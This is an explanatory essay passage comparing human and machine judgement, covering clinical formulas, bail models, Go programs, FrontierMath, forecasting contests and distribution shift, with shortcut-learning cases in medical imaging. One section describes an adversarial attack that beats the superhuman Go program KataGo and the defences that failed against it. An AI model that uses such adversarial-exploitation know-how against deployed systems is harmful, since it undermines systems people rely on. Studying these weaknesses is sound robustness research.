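| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children on familiar letters, but all four fell well behind them on symbols. But the study limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps, so the result applies only to a model's immediate answers and not to what it can do when it works through a problem.

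Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the shuffled-alphabet test on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's figures from 2024. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models answered between 83% and 91% of analogy questions correctly, but none of those questions used altered alphabets. Newer models have also made the column's evidence from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to every solver, out of date. A current reasoning model would probably solve most of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles by writing out the letters' positions, but this is a guess.

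### Differences of kind and of degree

The clearest difference in kind is that people's brains change as they reason, while a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. This depends on how developers build and run their systems, and saved notes already partly compensate for fixed weights. The source of the final goal also differs in kind, because a developer deliberately sets a model's objective and nobody did that for humans. Prediction and intervention differ in kind too, but that difference depends on the type of evidence available, so a person who can only read old records is limited in the same way as a model trained on them.

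The difference in how much language people and machines need is one of degree, though it is a factor in the hundreds of thousands and has grown since GPT-3. Satisficing and noise are also matters of degree, since both people and machines stop short of the best answer and give inconsistent ones.

Models have narrowed the gap with humans most in learning from a few examples in a prompt and in solving unfamiliar puzzles when they have time or tools to work through them. It is less clear how far they have narrowed it in handling small changes to familiar tasks, because the best evidence comes from models that are now two or more years old.

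## Where do AI systems outperform people, and why there?

Formulas predicted outcomes better than experts decades before machine learning became common. Programs have since overtaken people at chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems came close to full marks on a test of research-level mathematics and won a forecasting contest against people. These successes differ too much for a single explanation. For each one, it helps to ask what the developers optimised, where the feedback came from, how the system was compared with people, and what the score does not measure.

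### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the oldest of these comparisons famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). To predict whether a patient will relapse, a clinician can read the file and form a judgement, or a clerk can put facts from the file into a formula or look up how often similar patients relapsed. Meehl separated collecting the facts from combining them. A formula may use a clinician's impressions, such as her rating of how anxious the patient seems, and the question is whether she or the formula combines them better. In the 20 or so studies available to Meehl, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the clinician.

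*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and four colleagues, pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with experts, on matters ranging from medical diagnoses to success at college. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63, the experts in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Meehl put the experts' share of wins at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, but 8 out of 136 is nearer 6%. People who cite this work often forget how common the ties were, but a tie is still a reason to use the formula, because it costs less than an expert's time.

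Some clinicians objected that a frequency among many patients does not apply to an individual patient. Meehl replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his arguments, credits him with answering a range of such objections.

Optimisation explains only part of the formulas' success. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas could beat experts even when they weighted every fact equally instead of fitting the weights to data. Somebody still had to choose relevant facts and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Given those choices, much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, which the insurance underwriters in *Noise* lacked.

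*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considers prisoners for release after half their maximum sentence. Interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how prisoners behaved on parole, while a formula using three facts from the file did modestly better. Both results cover only the prisoners the board released, and nobody knows how the others would have behaved.

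### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

The same gap appears in the best-known comparison of judges with machine learning. After an arrest in New York, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on several hundred thousand past cases to predict this risk from the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record, but not race. They estimated that using the model's ranking to choose whom to jail could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

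These are simulations, which have to deal with the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains it with the same example. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Suppose judges jail every defendant who arrives drunk and shouting, and the records don't mention this behaviour. The known outcomes then come only from calm defendants, and a model trained on them may rate a shouting one as safe.

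Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the facts that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. The invented figures below show how this works.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 of 100 | 15 |
| Strict judge | 80 of 100 | 12 |
| Model, starting from the lenient judge's 90 and jailing the 10 it rates riskiest | 80 of 100 | 9 |

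The model jails ten people whom the lenient judge released, so the records show whether each of them missed court. In this example, six did. That leaves nine missed dates under the model, compared with twelve under a strict judge who released the same number of people. The comparison assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing danger signs that the records omit. It also doesn't test the model on the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so it is stronger evidence that the model can choose whom else to jail than that it can choose whom to release.

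The judges had met the defendants and knew more than the model did, yet they released about half of the 1% it rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. To find out why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges tend to treat noise as signal.

A judge may care about more than missed court dates, and jail a defendant who would certainly turn up because she thinks he'd hurt someone in the meantime. The journal version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) reports that all categories of crime, including violent crime, would also have fallen, and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. However, the study doesn't measure other harms of detention, such as losing a job after a month in jail.

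### The broken leg

Meehl described when a person should overrule a formula. In his example, as the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* tells it, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include the injury, so she can safely ignore the prediction. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information and so should rarely overrule a valid formula.

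People can lose accuracy by overruling a formula in cases they wrongly believe are exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, and in 20 cases a clinician knows a decisive fact that makes it wrong. If she overrules it only in those cases, she corrects 20 errors. Now suppose she also overrules it in 80 other cases on a hunch that is no better than chance, and the formula is right in 80% of them. She corrects 16 more errors but adds 64 new ones, so she ends up with 28 more errors than the formula alone. About 33 such hunches would be enough to cancel the gain from her 20 good overrides.

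*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events.

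Hiring managers had a similar record. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed about 15% longer once the firms used the test. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that their exceptions came more from mistakes or bias than from better knowledge.

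Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault produced wrong scores for a time. They used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could see much of the underlying information themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the family's history.

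The three studies are compatible. The hotline staff caught a fault in the inputs, which is close to a real broken-leg case, while most of the judges and managers weighed ordinary facts differently from a working formula. An employer could therefore ask anyone who overrides a formula to name the fact it lacks, and later check whether the override was right.

### Games that generate their own data

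Bail models depend on records that people made. Game-playing programs show that a system can become superhuman with no historical records at all.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind also trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead through possible moves.

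*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without the human games used to train its predecessor. It began with the rules and random play. A single network took in a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used these outputs to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. After each game, training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the real result. The improved network then made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

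The researchers also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. The two networks had different objectives, and good players' moves are only a proxy for winning moves.

AlphaZero, the next program in the series, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its opponent was a program because ordinary chess programs had been beating the best human players for years.

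Games suit optimisation unusually well. The rules determine who wins, so a system can be trained directly to win rather than to maximise a proxy, such as the points in CoastRunners. It can also play as many practice games as the computing budget allows, under exactly the rules that will apply in the match. Patient recovery can't be simulated this way because nobody can write down the rules that govern it.

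### How amateurs can beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a freely available program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it wasn't good at Go in general.

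In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets the Go program KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps playing as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Human players can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online, without computer help during play. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

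KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence had a defender and an attacker take turns training against each other over many rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

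KataGo is still strong in ordinary play, but that strength is an average over the positions that come up when strong programs play each other. If a dangerous ring appears in one such game in a million, KataGo's misjudgement of it hardly affects the training objective, and a test on ordinary games would almost never reveal it. An opponent who knows about the weakness can create such a ring in every game. A person who plays KataGo for fun can therefore expect to lose, but someone who bets money on it against all comers has reason to worry about the attack's 97% win rate.

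Such a fault should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change and training games are very easy to generate. The failure of three defences is therefore a bad sign for systems such as spam filters and fraud detectors, which face opponents in less controlled settings.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, so that models could not find the answers in their training data. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025. Most of the contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a small research question and turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. The best score was about 5% at first. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports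 that Epoch expected some of the problems to remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months after Tier 4 appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run code, then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a right answer and none otherwise. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count, so a score of 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

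The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in Tier 4 it fixed 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. Even a perfect mathematician would have lost marks on the first version, so early scores were probably a little too low, but the errors can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

OpenAI's role is a bigger worry, because the company paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it. When Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* appeared, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those and 55% of the 20 OpenAI had not seen, whereas cheating would produce the opposite pattern. The difference could be due to chance, and the check covers an older model than Astra. But Astra scored 97.6%, so it must have solved nearly all the hidden problems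 too, unless Epoch has since shown them to OpenAI.

Marking only the final answer does not check the argument behind it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several of the problems, found that models had reached valid answers to two of them through numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The writer of another problem thought that models failed on it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. Pantone also wrote the last unsolved problem, but according to 量子位, he found Astra's solution to that one close to his own.

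Nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the nearest evidence, a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 23 easier FrontierMath problems. Eight teams of four or five strong students and specialists had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. More time would probably have helped the teams, and none of them had an expert in every field. Breadth is part of a model's advantage here, because each Tier 4 problem has an author who can solve it, but no one person works in all the fields that the problems cover.

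Research also includes problems whose answers nobody knows. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had resolved ten longstanding questions, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. Without the number of failures, readers can't tell how often such attempts succeed, and the stories about the Wright brothers and Airbnb have the same weakness.

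*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how many problems from a fixed list AI models could solve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to give a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

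According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, but Epoch doesn't count these in the score. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. Luck plays a part in any single attempt. Astra solved one problem in all six tries, but two others in only one try out of three.

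Bloom chose problems that no human had solved, so people score zero by construction and 3% is not worse than human. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary research. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But the 97.6% result on Tier 4 doesn't carry over to open problems, where an answer within the model's reach may not exist.

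### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers when entrants submit their forecasts. Metaculus (2026), which runs such contests, gives this as a reason for testing AI on them. Its seasonal Metaculus Cup covers many kinds of events. Last summer's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship (*Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo). An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times).

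These entrants are large language models inside a program that organises their research. The program may assign parts of a question to different models, which collect data and then exchange arguments about the answer. AI companies optimise the underlying models through training, and the forecasting startups then optimise the instructions and sources, often by testing the system on old questions with snapshots of the information available at the time. A human forecaster can't do this, because she remembers how the events turned out. A model trained after an event can have the same problem, because its training data may include the result.

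A forecaster who works with the startup Preseen thinks that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). People often use judgement in place of research they have no time for, and a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

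He also compares Cup results to exhibition matches, and a calculation shows why. If people and AIs were equally good and a third of the serious entrants were AIs, an AI would win one Cup in three, and AIs would take at least three of the top five places about one time in five. So the September result doesn't show that AIs are better, but it would be very surprising if they were much worse. Profits on betting markets are weaker evidence still. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but with so many people betting, somebody was likely to make a huge profit by luck.

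Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between AIs and paid professionals. In the early 2025 round, described by Wilson and Bash of Metaculus, ten professionals answered 100 of the 424 questions and finished far ahead. A year later, 173 AI entrants forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals won again, but narrowly. According to Metaculus, the ten best AIs had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, each with a margin of uncertainty typically about 8.5 points wide, so their order means little. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another continuing test, found that AIs and the best human forecasters were statistically indistinguishable. Together, these results suggest that AIs and expert forecasters were roughly equal in the summer of 2026, about 18 months after AIs had been well behind.

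This refutes the claim that systems trained on the past cannot judge the future at all. The events had not happened when developers trained the models, so the models could not have scored well by remembering the outcomes. People also have only the past to learn from. But good scores on these questions are little evidence that AIs can forecast events with no useful precedent. The AIs read current news, most of the questions resolve within a few months, and past frequencies are a good guide to many of them. For example, if the price of oil has moved by more than 20% in one summer out of ten, 10% is a sensible starting estimate for next summer.

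Most questions in the contests are also about what will happen, and few are about what would happen if somebody acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question might be how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there still expected AIs to trail the best people. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government about what a tax cut would do, just as the recovery rates in the invented hospital could mislead a doctor about the drug.

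### Regular environments and prompt feedback

People also become reliable experts at some tasks and not at others. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds without knowing how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, and so do weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained. People who pick shares or predict political events years ahead do not meet them, however confident they feel.

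Go and mathematics meet both conditions especially well for a machine. The rules never change, and a computer can score millions of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few. People also become experts in these fields, and the machine overtakes them mainly because it gets far more practice.

In bail and clinical prediction, the cues are weak, and a judge rarely hears what became of the defendants she released, so she learns little from experience. A model can still find weak patterns in hundreds of thousands of records and apply them consistently. Delayed feedback also hinders a model less than a person, because it can learn from ten-year-old outcomes overnight. Models outperform human experts in such fields largely because the experts never had the chance to become very good. Kahneman and Klein similarly argued that formulas do well in irregular environments because they pick up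 weak cues and use them every time.

Forecasting fits the two conditions less well, since the world is irregular and a question may take months to resolve. Developers can test models on old questions, which gives them quicker feedback than people get, and the models research very quickly, which makes up for some of their weaker judgement. But the language models learned most of the relevant skills, such as reading a report and working out what follows from it, by training on other tasks.

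Each of these successes had many cases that were easy to score by a measure close to the real goal. KataGo had such cases, along with a perfectly regular environment and immediate feedback, but it still lost to a trick that an amateur can learn, because its practice had included too few rings of stones. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are therefore not enough for machines, which must also practise on the kinds of case they will meet in use. The bail model falls short here too, because its records contain no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would have jailed.

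## Why does a model trained on past data fail when conditions change?

Suppose a hospital's X-ray model misjudges 2% of adults and 20% of children. Adults make up 95% of the hospital's patients, so the overall error is 2.9%. If a clinic where 90% of patients are children uses the same model, the error there is 18.2%. The error is higher because the mix of patients is different, even though the model is no worse at reading any particular X-ray.

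For any model and any change of conditions,

error in use = error on the training distribution + (error in use − error on the training distribution).

This is true by arithmetic, but it separates a quantity that developers routinely measure from one that they usually don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the part in brackets as the penalty for changing distributions. That part, called the *shift term* here, is 15.3 percentage points for the clinic. It can be negative, as it would be if the clinic had developed the model and sold it to the hospital.

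A held-out test estimates error only on the training distribution, because its cases come from that distribution. Increasing the hospital's test set from 10,000 cases to a million would narrow the margin of error around its 2.9% estimate from about 1.4 points to 0.14. The shift term would still be 15.3 points, so the clinic would learn nothing new from the larger test.

### A bound on the error in a new population

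To say anything about the shift term, a developer needs to know or assume something about the new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what would be enough for yes-or-no classification. They call the training distribution the *source* and the distribution in use the *target*. For every model in the family that training can choose from,

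target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty that comes from estimating d on a finite sample.

The source error is how often the model is wrong under the old conditions.

The quantity ½d measures how much the source and target populations differ, relative to this family of models. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. If ½d is small, two models that nearly always agree on source cases will also nearly always agree on target cases.

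The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. If it is large, no model in the family does well on both populations, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the target.

The proof compares the trained model, h, with h*, the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

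Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email and then gives to a new user. Suppose she receives the same kinds of email as everyone else, so d is zero. A tenth of the email is newsletters, which the current users mark as spam and she wants to read. Any filter will misclassify each newsletter either for her or for them, so λ is 10%. A filter that is perfect for the current users has a source error of zero, so its error for her can be at most 10%, and here it is exactly that.

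The company can estimate d without knowing which of her messages are spam, by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. The more accurate the classifier is, the more the populations differ. But λ depends on her judgements of what is spam, and if the company had enough of those, it could measure the error on her messages directly and wouldn't need the bound. In practice, developers assume λ is small because people mostly agree about the task, as they do about most spam.

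For large neural networks, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose every input in use differs from every training input, and the family of models is flexible enough to contain two that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the new ones. Then ½d equals 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. The trained model might still do well, but the bound can't rule out failure.

### Kinds of shift

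Statisticians classify shifts by what changes. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not. The children's clinic is an example if the same X-ray would mean the same thing in both places.

In *label shift*, the outcomes become more or less frequent, while the cases with a given outcome look as they did before. Suppose a model detects influenza in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. In a winter week when 20% of patients have influenza, 82% of the model's positive results are correct. In summer, when 1% have it, only 15% are correct. The overall error rate still falls slightly, from 6% to about 5%, because fewer patients have influenza. A clinic that watched only the overall error rate would conclude that the model had improved, even though most of the model's positive results were now false.

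In *concept shift*, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. A borrower with a certain income and variable-rate mortgage might repay comfortably when interest rates are 2% and default when they are 7%. If the bank's model doesn't take the interest rate as an input, it makes the same prediction in both cases.

The relation can also differ between two data sets that seem to record the same thing. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024) describes neural networks trained to predict which gambles people accept. Some of the networks that did best on a set of more than 13,000 gambles failed to predict choices in smaller psychological experiments.

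Finally, wholly new inputs may appear. A spam filter might receive its first messages in Portuguese after a user changes jobs. These could be mostly spam or mostly messages from her new colleagues, and both possibilities fit the old data equally well. A filter trained on those data will treat the messages the same way in either case, so in at least one case it will do badly. Zhao argues more generally that if some inputs never occur in training and nothing is known about how their outcomes relate to those of the old inputs, no method that uses only the old data can guarantee a low error on them. A system may still be able to detect that an input is unfamiliar, even if it can't predict the right answer.

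Anyone who names the type of shift is making a hypothesis about what has stayed the same. Zhao warns that people often call a change covariate shift without checking that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable.

### A shortcut that the test rewards

The model may also have learned the wrong relation in the first place. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a model might have to label photographs as "cow" or "camel", with equal numbers of each, using two clues: the background and the shape of the body. The background indicates the right animal in 95% of the training photographs, since cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. Body shape does so in 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. The two clues go wrong independently.

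| Which clues are right | Training photographs | Photographs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 18% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 2% |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 72% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 8% |

When the background and the shape suggest the same answer, the model should give that answer. When they suggest different answers, the background is right about twice as often as the shape (9.5% of all photographs against 4.5%), so the best rule is to always follow the background. That rule scores 95% on the held-out test and a rule that follows shape scores 90%, so a developer who chooses by test score will choose the background rule.

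She then sells the model to a zoo, where only 20% of the backgrounds match the animal. The background rule scores 20% there, much worse than tossing a coin, while the shape rule still scores 90%.

The optimisation worked correctly, because the background rule was the best one for the training distribution. A million more photographs from the same source would only have made the developer more confident in it. A less drastic change than a move to a zoo can also make the shape rule the better one. The background rule's score equals the share of backgrounds that match, so the shape rule does better once that share drops below 90%.

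Photographs from a second place could reveal the problem, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose the background rule is right 60% of the time in the second place, while the shape rule is still right 90% of the time. If one photograph in ten comes from there, the background rule scores 91.5% on the combined data, which is still higher than the shape rule. If half do, it scores 77.5%, which is lower.

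Medical data contain similar clues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors already considered cancerous. The ink was informative in the training images because a doctor may know things that a photograph doesn't show. But it would be missing when a doctor used the network to help decide whether a lesion was cancerous.

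### Equal scores and different behaviour

Suppose instead that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every body is clearly visible. The background rule and the shape rule then both score 100%. Training will produce one of these rules or a mixture of the two, and the test can't show which.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently under new conditions. Which model the developer gets may depend on choices made for convenience, such as the random numbers used to set the initial weights.

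In the earlier photographs, using shape alone lowered the test score by five points. Here it would not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a developer who can find out which rule her model uses, for instance by testing it on cows photographed on sand, can insist on the right one.

In a standard epidemic model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Data from those weeks determine this difference but not β and D separately. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20, so the two pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at 1.5% with the first pair and 48% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues ran simulations of this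 kind and found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started. Epidemiologists address this problem by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

The researchers found the same problem in a real medical application, where they built 1,000 models to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster as a stand-in for the others, and the 1,000 models differed in which ones they used. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classified as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 means an identical order, so the British test scores were almost no help in choosing a good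 model for the other group. A standard method for selecting the variants did slightly better than random selection on the British test and no better on the non-British one.

The researchers trained fifty large image models, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models scored 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. On stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual images, they differed in ways that the standard test scores did not predict.

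A mathematical analysis in the same work suggests why this is hard to avoid. It compares very large, simplified networks that have the same error under ordinary conditions but different random features. For any one of them, some small change to the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects the others. So retraining a model after finding a weakness may replace that weakness with another.

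### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Most groups took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so a network could do very well by recognising the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to test this. Their first data set combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain and had 1,596 X-rays of infected patients and 96,270 of uninfected ones. They trained networks on each data set, then tested them on held-out images from the same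 set and on images from the other.

Networks trained on the first set did well on its held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish set also did well on its held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere, although the researchers had expected them to be more reliable because all the Spanish images came from one region. In the Spanish set, the uninfected patients had all attended one hospital, while the infected patients had attended several, at a different time.

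DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the clues the networks were using. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the left or right side of the body, and hospitals use different styles of letter. When the researchers swapped these letters between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

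Simpler models lost as much performance, so the networks' complexity does not seem to explain the drop. Infected patients whose lungs looked normal may have made the task harder on the Spanish images, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The networks used some information from the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, because some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. One was the position of the patient, and a network might also exploit a patient's sex if more men than women were infected. A test in another hospital can therefore miss a shortcut. The "minority" is a reasonable inference, since the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

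Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients' images in COVIDx, a popular data set assembled by computer scientists. Three data sets curated by medical professionals had no such differences. However, one of the three supplied the Spanish images of infected patients that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a data set that passes a check for two particular shortcuts can still allow others when combined with images from elsewhere.

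### A sepsis warning in ordinary use

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, developed a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals used the model. Epic reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

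Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

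Part of the drop came from how performance was measured rather than from different patients. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range that Epic had reported. By then, doctors have often noticed that the patient is ill and ordered tests or antibiotics, and these orders appear in the records that the model uses.

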